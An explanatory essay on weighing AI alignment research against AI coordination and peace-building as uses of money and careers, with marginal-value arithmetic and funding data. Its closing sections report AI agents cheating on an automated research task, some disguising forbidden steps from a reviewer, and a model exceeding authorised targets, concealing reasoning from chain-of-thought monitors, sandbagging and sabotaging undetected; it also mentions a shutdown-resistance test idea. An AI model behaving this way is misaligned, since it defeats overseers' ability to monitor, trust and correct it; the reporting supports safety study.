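# AI alignment research versus coordination and peace-building: how to compare their value

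## The two kinds of work and the choice between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers fear that it could lead to a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. People who want to use their money or careers to lower that risk have two main options. One is to support alignment research, which is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The other is to support coordination, which includes safety agreements between rival companies, treaties between states and, in the broadest sense, efforts to make war less likely and help governments make better decisions. Donors and researchers have argued since at least 2013 about which does more good.

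### How advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so they cannot simply read off what a system will try to do. If its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, researchers call it misaligned. The outcome they fear most is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A misaligned system would cause this only if it could also evade oversight and carry out long plans, and tended to use those abilities. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to the report, models have become better since January 2025 at planning and at undermining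 oversight, which makes their abilities harder to evaluate.

Rivalry between the makers of AI could also cause a catastrophe, even if each system did what its own side wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a race between the United States and China could end in war. A race speeds up the automation of weapons, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis and may tempt a weaker nuclear power to hand launch decisions to a machine. Because inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles, both governments may overrate their chances of winning. A government may also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or stop its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures to a first strike. Rendall and colleagues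 answer that the fear alone could make states quick to fire.

Rivalry can add to the risk of misalignment when competition leads a developer to cut corners on safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds) of 272 experts, lists these "competitive dynamics" among the risks from AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, reports growing concern among safety researchers that leading developers have already quietly raised the level of risk at which they act, released models without published safety evaluations, and switched off safeguards from one generation of models to the next. This concern does not establish how much of the change competition caused.

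### Alignment research and three levels of coordination

An alignment project can be quite small. Readers sketched one in the comments on *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a GPT-4-era post by sammyboiz on the main forum for effective altruists (EAs), who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. A researcher would prompt a language model to resist shutdown, without hinting at any method, and record whether it only pleads with the user or also writes malicious code and starts copies of itself. One commenter thought we would learn more about the difficulty of alignment by asking whether developers can build a useful general system that does not resist shutdown by default. If they can, they need only avoid building systems that do resist, but if resistance comes with usefulness, every developer has the problem.

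AI coordination covers the agreements, rules and shared practices by which developers or states limit how fast or how dangerously they build AI. For example, a participant in the Delphi study proposed that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Members of a mutual share the cost of one another's accidents, so each has a reason to police the rest. The proposed mutual would also set minimum standards for the industry and pool safety research. The participant expected developers to see the value of this, since all of them would suffer from the backlash to an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in the United States in 1979.

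The same participant felt less certain about states. The campaign group PauseAI wants governments to agree on an international moratorium on the most capable general-purpose models, and sammyboiz urges readers to join the group, where tasks can be as modest as putting up posters and writing letters.

Peace-building and institutional improvement are broader kinds of work, which lower the chance of war or improve collective decisions in general without focusing on AI. One such project would get governments and commentators to make precise forecasts and then hold them accountable for the results, following the approach of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, then a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, gave Wiblin (2017) this example in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. Peace is relevant to the comparison because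 war may push people to deploy AI systems that they cannot fully control, though Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) call this the most speculative of the links they examine in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

Whether a technical result reaches a product depends partly on what developers must spend or give up to use it. The alignment tax is the extra burden of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. In *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, this includes money, developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance. Suppose a developer has to run its safer model twice on every request, and keep the better answer, to match the quality of a less safe one. Its computing bill for answering requests doubles, a tax of 100 per cent. With no tax, a company would lose nothing by aligning its systems. At the opposite extreme, which LessWrong contributors call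 "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of a system's performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. The contributors expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates efforts to get developers to accept the tax from efforts to reduce it, a distinction that also appears in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*.

### Targeted and broad interventions

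Both technical and political work can also be either targeted or broad. In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead asked whether people who care about the very long run should focus on specific pivotal challenges or build humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones. Beckstead's doctoral thesis (2013) defines a targeted approach as one that aims at a specific effect on the far future, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad approach, such as better education for talented young people, relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Most options fall between the two.

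The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* also points out that "broad" can mean either that an action has many separate paths to its result or that each path has many steps. Promoting peace is broad in both senses, because it could reduce the risk of human extinction in countless ways, each involving a long sequence of events. Handing out bed nets against malaria works in one way and in a few steps. An AI treaty acts on one named risk, but only after negotiation, ratification, inspection and compliance. If breadth is judged by the number of paths, AI treaties belong with alignment research at the targeted end, while peace and better forecasting belong at the broad end. A donor who prefers political work to technical work therefore still has to decide how broad that work should be.

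The best-known argument for breadth comes from Brian Tomasik, an essayist on altruism. He imagined an altruist in 1800 who knew nothing of game theory, computation or most of modern economics. This person would almost certainly have failed to pick the right concrete issue for later centuries, but might have guessed correctly that world peace, wisdom and good social institutions would matter. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, replies that most of today's risk comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century, so narrow work now has targets that it lacked in 1800. He adds that broad work already receives vastly more money. Tomasik's doubt was also limited to picking the right concrete issue "more than a few decades out", so it doesn't apply to someone who expects AGI within ten or twenty years.

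Beckstead himself had moved towards the targeted end by 2017. He told Wiblin that he had long waited for an expert to produce a hidden argument that AI mattered less than it seemed, but had largely not heard one. He suggested that people should lean broad if they think unknown technologies make the future unforeseeable beyond five or ten years, and targeted if they think people can anticipate and prepare for particular dangers. Wiblin had a further worry about broad work, that faster economic growth also empowers people who do harm, on purpose or by accident. Both men made an exception for better moral values, and Beckstead extended it to wisdom, forecasting and functional bureaucracies. The objection therefore has much less force against improving institutions than against growth.

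### Tomasik's essay of 2013

Tomasik compared technical research directly with international cooperation in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He predicted that the armed forces of powerful countries would not leave AGI in private hands indefinitely, so governments would probably build it first or at least end up controlling it. The more hostile governments are to one another, he argued, the more inclined they are to use AI as a weapon. He also assumed that whoever builds the first AGI can take over the world, which makes building it "the ultimate arms race". A government in an arms race will skimp on safety to improve its odds of winning, and a country in a cold war is unlikely to build an AI that gives weight to its enemy's values.

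In a later revision, Tomasik discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that rival teams would not share what they learn about controlling AI. He noted that they would also not share what they learn about making it more capable. Secrecy would then slow the race as well as make it less safe, and he could not tell which effect was larger.

Tomasik's prediction about governments has not come true so far, since companies still build the leading systems. However, Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. By Tomasik's reasoning, private leadership is little reason for optimism, because two governments might agree on a treaty, while a dozen private developers might find coordination impossible.

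To head off a race he wanted more robust arms control, and he listed other things that might help:

- stronger international institutions, able to enforce rules against a state that breaks them, and in the long run some form of global governance
- better non-proliferation treaties, with better ways to verify that states comply
- research in game theory and international relations on what causes arms races
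- moral tolerance, which weakens nationalism
- trade, democracy and other forces that have historically made war less likely

The list runs from arms control to world peace, so the essay compares alignment research with a mix of targeted and broad work. A reader could reasonably see little value in trade promotion as a response to AI but a good deal in research on verification. Tomasik regarded verification as a weak point. When a commenter on the original LessWrong version objected that a secret project might need only a few programmers in a few rooms, he agreed that limits on AI would be much harder to check than limits on nuclear weapons. He also quoted Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no arms-control agreement had held back a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue.

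A friend had warned Tomasik that talk of an AI race might start one, because governments that took the idea seriously would begin earlier and leave less time for safety work. Tomasik consulted people privately before posting and concluded that the danger was small. He reasoned that films had already spread the idea of super-powerful AI, that governments cannot design verification for a technology they do not understand, and that early warning leaves time to negotiate. He thought that if he was wrong, people could still promote international cooperation without mentioning AI. By September 2026 the question had lost most of its practical interest because the idea of a race had already reached governments. Rendall and colleagues quote the American president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

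Tomasik compared the two directly in only one sentence: "I suspect more direct MIRI-type research has higher expected value". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that at the time worked on the theory of safe AI. He gave no calculation, so his view deserves about the weight of a hunch from someone who had thought about both sides. On cost-effectiveness, he said only that cheap opportunities may be scarce because many people already want world peace, but that nuclear non-proliferation seemed short of money even compared with anti-poverty charities. He also thought international cooperation was a good cause for effective altruists who did not want to fund MIRI.

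### The next grant or career

The choice today, as when Tomasik was advising donors, is where the next grant or career should go, not which field matters more as a whole. Someone can believe that humanity is lost without alignment research and still give the next million dollars to treaty work, if alignment researchers already have all the money they can use well. For a career, what matters is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a person's work and what would have happened without it. A researcher who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled adds little, however important the job is.

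People who face this choice today fall roughly into four camps. The first puts alignment first, because agreements can only provide more time and somebody must still find out how to build a system that does what its makers intend. The second, which includes sammyboiz, puts AI agreements first. It answers that much alignment research also speeds up AI progress, and that a company in a race may not adopt a safeguard that takes time and effort. The third would work on broad conditions first, because peace, sound institutions and good values improve many possible futures. MacAskill (2025) comes close to this view in *Introducing Better Futures*, where he argues that a future without extinction or AI takeover could still fall far short of what is possible. The fourth wants both kinds of work together. Rendall and colleagues, for example, urge the United States to improve AI safety on its own and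 in cooperation with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

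## What the next unit of effort is worth

Someone deciding where to send the next million dollars needs to know how much risk the money would remove in each field. Hardly anyone can estimate this directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing careers, splits the estimate into three parts that are easier to judge. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. Many writers call the first two importance and tractability.

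*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of this framework, sets the parts out as ratios:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

If we multiply the three factors, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, this is true by definition, whatever the relation between money and results. To predict what a new grant will do, we also need an assumption about how returns change as a field grows.

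### Why each doubling might do the same good

The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of resources brings the same benefit. Going from $100 million to $200 million would do as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this assumption in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford.

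He imagines a field with many separate problems, some of which take a week to solve and others a decade. Suppose there are about as many problems at each level of difficulty, each level is ten times harder than the one before, and the harder problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easy problems then need ten times as much effort for each new level, for the same benefit. He finds roughly the same result if they choose problems perfectly, by benefit per unit of effort. If they know nothing and work on everything at once, returns fall slightly more slowly.

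Some evidence suggests that real fields behave this way. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason. The rule is weaker in new fields. Work by Roland Wagner-Döbler suggests that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Research on AI treaties is new, and so is much alignment research.

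### The marginal formula

Let S be the risk that a field addresses, in percentage points, f the share of it that a doubling of resources would solve, and R the field's resources in a year. One doubling then removes S × f of risk. Raising resources from R to R + d is only a fraction of a doubling, namely log₂(1 + d/R), so it removes

S × f × log₂(1 + d/R).

A logarithm to base 2 is the natural logarithm divided by ln 2, which is about 0.69. When d is small compared with R, the natural logarithm of 1 + d/R is almost exactly d/R. The risk removed is therefore about

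S × f × d / (R × ln 2).

The framework's three parts are importance (S), tractability (f), and neglectedness, which enters through R because halving R doubles what the next dollar achieves.

The result does not depend much on returns being exactly logarithmic. If they follow a square root instead, and f still describes the next doubling, the figure is 16 per cent lower. The ranking of two fields stays the same if both follow the same curve. The shape of the curve matters more when updating an old estimate. When a field doubles in size, the value of the next dollar falls by half under logarithmic returns but by only 29 per cent under square-root returns. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. For GiveWell, a global-health charity evaluator,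 it used a flatter curve in 2021, on which a doubling lowers the value of the next dollar by about 23 per cent.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the arithmetic works.

| Field | Risk addressed (S) | Share solved per doubling (f) | Yearly resources (R) | Risk removed by $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 points | 5% | $500 million | 0.0014 points |
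| AI coordination | 6 points | 2% | $50 million | 0.0035 points |
| Peace-building, all general spending | 1 point | 1% | $20 billion | 0.0000007 points |
| Peace-building, great-power diplomacy only | 1 point | 1% | $50 million | 0.0003 points |

Doubling alignment research would cost $500 million and remove half a percentage point of risk (5 per cent of 10 points). Doubling AI coordination would remove only 0.12 points, but it would cost $50 million. A million dollars therefore does about 2.4 times as much good in coordination, lowering the risk by about one chance in 29,000, compared with one in 69,000 for alignment.

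This lead is fragile, because alignment comes out ahead if a doubling of coordination work would solve less than about 0.8 per cent of its part of the problem, and in practice it would be hard to tell 0.8 per cent from 2 per cent. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100. The lead here is a factor of 2.4, which is less than one point, so by that standard a donor has almost no reason to prefer one field to the other based on these numbers.

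The value of f matters so much because it is the hardest of the three to find. In a field with measurable progress, a donor can estimate it from past results. Cotton-Barratt considers medical research whose funding grows by 3 per cent a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3 per cent increase then adds 0.6 months, so a doubling, which takes about 23 years at that rate, adds about 14 months. Nobody can observe the chance of an AI catastrophe falling in this way, but a donor can start from a judgement about success. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that researchers will have solved alignment by the time spending has risen a hundredfold. That is about 6.6 doublings, so if she spreads the chance evenly over them, f is about 7.5 per cent. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* suggests that a doubling might reduce the damage by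 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, and by 1 per cent where it is slow. The values in the table all lie towards the slow end, and the next section looks at the evidence for such values.

### Which resources count

By the table's numbers, peace-building is either about 2,000 times or about five times worse than alignment research, depending only on which pool of resources the million dollars joins. A donor who thinks of peace as a field that includes all aid programmes and peacekeeping missions will dismiss peace-building, while one who thinks only of diplomacy between great powers will find the choice close.

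80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow causes tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health, and that a motivated person can make a cause look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundary. Its guide recommends using the same definition for every part of the estimate. In the table, S and f stayed the same when R fell from $20 billion to $50 million, which assumes that an extra $50 million for diplomacy would prevent as much risk as an extra $20 billion for peace work in general.

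This might be true if most peace spending goes to civil wars that have little to do with AI. But if great-power diplomacy is no better per dollar than other peace spending, doubling it would solve only about 0.004 per cent of the problem, and peace would again be more than a thousand times worse than alignment. So a donor can't justify peace-building just by choosing a smaller pool of spending, and needs some reason to think that the work in that pool is unusually effective.

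Effort that helps a cause by accident needs the same care. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the people who are deliberately working on a problem. When much of the useful work happens elsewhere, it instead lowers its estimate of the problem's solvability, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. An AI company that makes its products more obedient for commercial reasons does some alignment work of this kind, and a foreign ministry does some peace-building. A donor can leave this work out of R only if she allows for it in f.

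In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argue that this style of reasoning hides ignorance behind precise-looking numbers. They also suspect that it favours dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. Their example of a neglected chain runs from human rights violations to democratic erosion, then to a failure of coordination, and finally to an inability to deal with threats to human survival. They accept that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

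Their objection is strongest against the peace-building rows, where f stands for a long causal chain that nobody has measured. It is weaker against using the arithmetic to find out what a disagreement is about. For example, two donors who disagree about coordination might find that they agree on the risk and the funding, but that one puts f at 0.2 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. The first would then rank alignment about four times higher, and the second would rank coordination 12 times higher.

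### Money in 2025 and 2026

Funding for AI safety has grown so quickly that any value of R needs a date. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Some of these commitments cover several years of work. The totals also include computer security and training programmes, so they overstate funding for alignment research in the strict sense.

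Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, compiled its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from public grant lists, job advertisements, announcements and some private messages. The entries for its 13 funders add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The 2026 figure is much less certain than the 2025 one. It includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but by 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. Another $200 million is a target that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy has since removed from its website.

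Manifund does not divide these totals between technical and political work, and many of the funders support both, but some individual sums show the scale of each. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. By comparison, the Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $450,000 over two years for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world.

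Coordination has also started to attract larger amounts of money. The Astralis Foundation, which works on international cooperation in Asia and on AI safety and governance in Europe, planned to direct about $100 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that begin inspecting one another under independent supervision.

These sums change the invented example. If R for alignment is $1 billion rather than $500 million, all else equal, the next million does half as much good there, and coordination leads by a factor of 4.8. If the money for coordination has also doubled, to $100 million, the lead returns to 2.4. A donor who thinks treaty work has almost no money would therefore benefit from checking whether that is still true this year.

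Conflict prevention is harder to count than either kind of AI work. Diplomats, soldiers, aid workers and arms inspectors all do some of it as part of other jobs, so the total depends on how much of each job is included. The example uses $20 billion for a broad definition and $50 million for a narrow one, and neither figure is an estimate of actual spending.

### People in 2025

Head counts give a different picture from money. One unofficial count, from September 2025, lists 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety, and 489 at 45 organisations doing policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 its compiler estimated about 300 and 100 respectively, so the policy side has grown much faster. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety at organisations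 that also did other work.

Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of one Californian research centre said that it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at a centre in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions. The figures show that the two fields have similar numbers of people, but little more.

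In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a narrower count, covering only people in the United States who study AI governance or try to persuade politicians to act on it. He sorted them by the job titles on websites and LinkedIn profiles, counting "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research and "government relations associate" as advocacy, and divided managers and support staff between the two. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors and the ten staff of his own group.

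Some researchers also talk to politicians. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that all of them spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which still left a ratio of almost three to one. He concluded that the field should move people from research into advocacy. In his view, researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective, much as a surveyor helps builders. A surveyor is worth having on a site with a thousand builders, but on a site with only one or two, he would be more useful as another builder.

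He stood to benefit from this conclusion, because his group did advocacy and had been unable to get money from most AI safety funders. He kept his list of names private but offered to show it to people with specific concerns. The analogy works if good proposals already exist and only need promoting. It works less well for verification. Tomasik thought nobody yet knew how to check compliance, and advocates would have little to promote until somebody did.

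Using people instead of dollars in the formula can reverse the ranking. With S and f as in the table, and 620 people in alignment and 489 in coordination, one more person does about 3.3 times as much good in alignment as in coordination. If the coordination pool contains only Green-Lowe's 56 advocates, one more person does about 2.7 times as much good in coordination as in alignment.

For cases like this, 80,000 Hours recommends measuring a field by whichever input makes up most of its resources, and counts ten full-time staff as equivalent to $1 million. On that basis the 620 technical staff are worth only $62 million, so money is the better measure for alignment, and that favours coordination. But Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on how much it can do, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If alignment is short of people, someone offering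 labour may do more good there, even though someone offering money would do more good in coordination.

### Average value and marginal value

Judging the next grant by what a field has achieved per dollar so far, as people often do, overstates the grant's value when returns are diminishing. Suppose each doubling of spending on alignment research, starting from $1 million, removes half a point of risk. Growing to $500 million takes about nine doublings, which remove 4.5 points, or an average of 0.009 points per million dollars. The next million removes 0.0014 points, less than a sixth of that average.

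The same mistake is easy to make about careers. Suppose a thousand researchers together have a 10 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. That averages a hundredth of a percentage point each, but the thousandth researcher probably adds less. Five hundred researchers would probably have much more than a 5 per cent chance, because they would have taken the best projects first. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about childhood vaccination. It is one of the most effective ways to improve global health, but it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor because governments and large foundations already pay for so much of it.

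*Stop asking how good is this to decide between donation*, a post from a team that recommends donations, argues that donors should not wait for the opportunities that the team is most enthusiastic about. If a donor does not fund the best project on the list, somebody else will, so her donation to it in effect pays for whichever project would otherwise have missed out.

### What would have happened anyway

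Cotton-Barratt's method centres on counterfactual impact. The average value of research would be the right measure only if work skipped now could never be done later. Usually somebody else would do it eventually, so the grant makes it happen sooner.

The value of getting a result sooner depends on when it is needed. Suppose an alignment researcher finds a method two years before anyone else would have. If developers build a dangerous system during those two years, her work may be what prevents a disaster, but if they build it ten years later, she has added very little. A campaigner for an AI safety law should also ask whether the law would have passed without her, and how soon.

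Large funders complicate this comparison. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for a project anyway, a smaller donor who pays for it first leaves Coefficient Giving with more money, which is valuable only if it would spend that money well. Since the organisation is short of staff time rather than cash, the extra money may do less good than the project itself. However, it expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A donor who finds and investigates one of those proposals may achieve more than one who adds to a grant that Coefficient Giving has already approved. The same applies to political work wherever a large funder is ready to pay.

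### Treaties and other all-or-nothing projects

The expected return to treaty work can be a smooth curve even though a treaty either comes into force or doesn't. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that a project fails completely until spending reaches some threshold and succeeds completely after that. If nobody knows where the threshold is, each extra dollar has some chance of being the one that crosses it, so the expected return is smooth.

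For example, suppose an AI treaty would succeed if its supporters' annual spending reached some threshold between $50 million and $800 million. That range covers four doublings. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of them, each doubling adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. If the treaty would remove 8 per cent of the risk that coordination addresses, f is 25 per cent of 8 per cent, or 2 per cent, the figure in the invented example. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* says that such methods could "perhaps" apply to political lobbying as well as to research.

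Smoothing works less well when people know roughly where the threshold is. A little more money may be worth far more than the formula suggests to a campaign two votes short of ratification, and almost nothing to one thirty votes short. In such cases it would be better to estimate the chance of winning the missing votes. Alignment research could face the same problem if one discovery mattered much more than all the others, because Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns in a whole field excludes that case.

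Single organisations can also have increasing returns, even when their field does not. *Returns Functions and Funding Gaps* explains that a group expecting a large sum can take more risks, while one that gets small, unexpected donations will probably spend each on its least valuable activity. A treaty campaign that needs a permanent office before it can do anything useful may therefore gain more from $5 million promised in advance than from five surprise gifts of $1 million. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas, so they matter more when choosing a grantee than when choosing a field.

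Lobbying is also harder to value because the other side can respond. Suppose that the chance of passing an AI law depends on the ratio between what its supporters and its opponents spend. If both sides raise their spending by 2 per cent, the ratio doesn't change and the extra money achieves nothing. The original formula doesn't include opponents. To allow for them, a donor can reduce the estimate for coordination by the share of its effect that she expects their response to cancel. In the invented example, coordination loses its lead over alignment research if opponents cancel about 58 per cent of what the extra money would otherwise achieve. Only lobbying that the grant provokes should count towards this share. If companies would have spent the same amount against the law anyway, their opposition is already part of the reason f is low.

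## What alignment research and AI agreements have achieved

In the invented example, the ranking depended mostly on f, the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. This share was assumed to be 5 per cent for alignment research and 2 per cent for AI coordination. Past results can help a donor judge whether such figures are reasonable, but only if those results would carry over to far more capable systems. A training method that makes today's models more honest might fail on later ones, and a treaty that worked for missiles might not work for software.

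### AI agents as alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much alignment research AI agents can do by themselves. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to retrain small, openly available models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, took part in the study.

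For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the score where the other agents could read it. A separate AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used the test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

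The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

For example, a model that is truthful in 40 per cent of cases before training and 85 per cent afterwards has closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by training for only one test. The researchers also excluded methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

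The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had worked with.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had spent an average of two and a half years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal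 at only 20 per cent.

The comparison favours the agents because the humans had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure and learned from each. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. In that division, people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They add that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

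### Whether the results would carry over

If AI systems become better than people at alignment research, developers may want each model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by giving Claude Sonnet 5 a copy of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. However, the two models score 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the result is little evidence of how well a model could align a far more capable successor.

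The approach also works only where a test for the failure exists. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and others may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They did not check whether the improvements last through long periods of further training on other tasks. The evidence supports their title, which includes the qualifier "well-characterized", better than it supports the title of another version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

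The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these they resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to get a forbidden step past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. The agents made little effort to hide their cheating, but later agents might hide it better.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect worse problems in research that nobody can score automatically. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI agents would make errors that people fail to notice, for four reasons:

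- Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.
- The agents' mistakes may not look like human mistakes.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that no human can evaluate.
- Agents that share the same training may all make the same mistake, so agreement between them proves little.

Even correct pieces of research could then add up to an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of work.

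How much the experiment should raise a donor's estimate of f depends on how much of the risk from misalignment comes from failures that researchers can measure. If such failures make up a fifth of the risk, and doubling alignment research would remove 20 per cent of that fifth but only 1 per cent of the rest, then f is 0.2 × 20 per cent plus 0.8 × 1 per cent, or 4.8 per cent, which is close to the figure in the invented example. If measurable failures make up only a twentieth of the risk, f falls to about 2 per cent, so two donors who agree about the experiment could still disagree by more than a factor of two about the value of the next grant.

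### Progress and setbacks at OpenAI

Commercial models offer a different kind of evidence, because developers apply alignment research to them under pressure to make them useful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports another test, which the company designed after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. When given a difficult or impossible task without its usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

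The company ran these tests on its own product. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra overstepped its limits more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulated security tests run without the standard safeguards.

Astra is also harder to monitor. Models like it write out their reasoning before answering, in a "chain of thought" that developers can read to catch them planning something forbidden. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests where it told the model to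 hide, and that it found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text.

If a model misbehaves less in tests but is also harder to monitor because it conceals its reasoning better, we can be less sure how much of the improvement is real. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment other than reading its chain of thought. A donor looking for neglected technical work could start by funding research on such methods.

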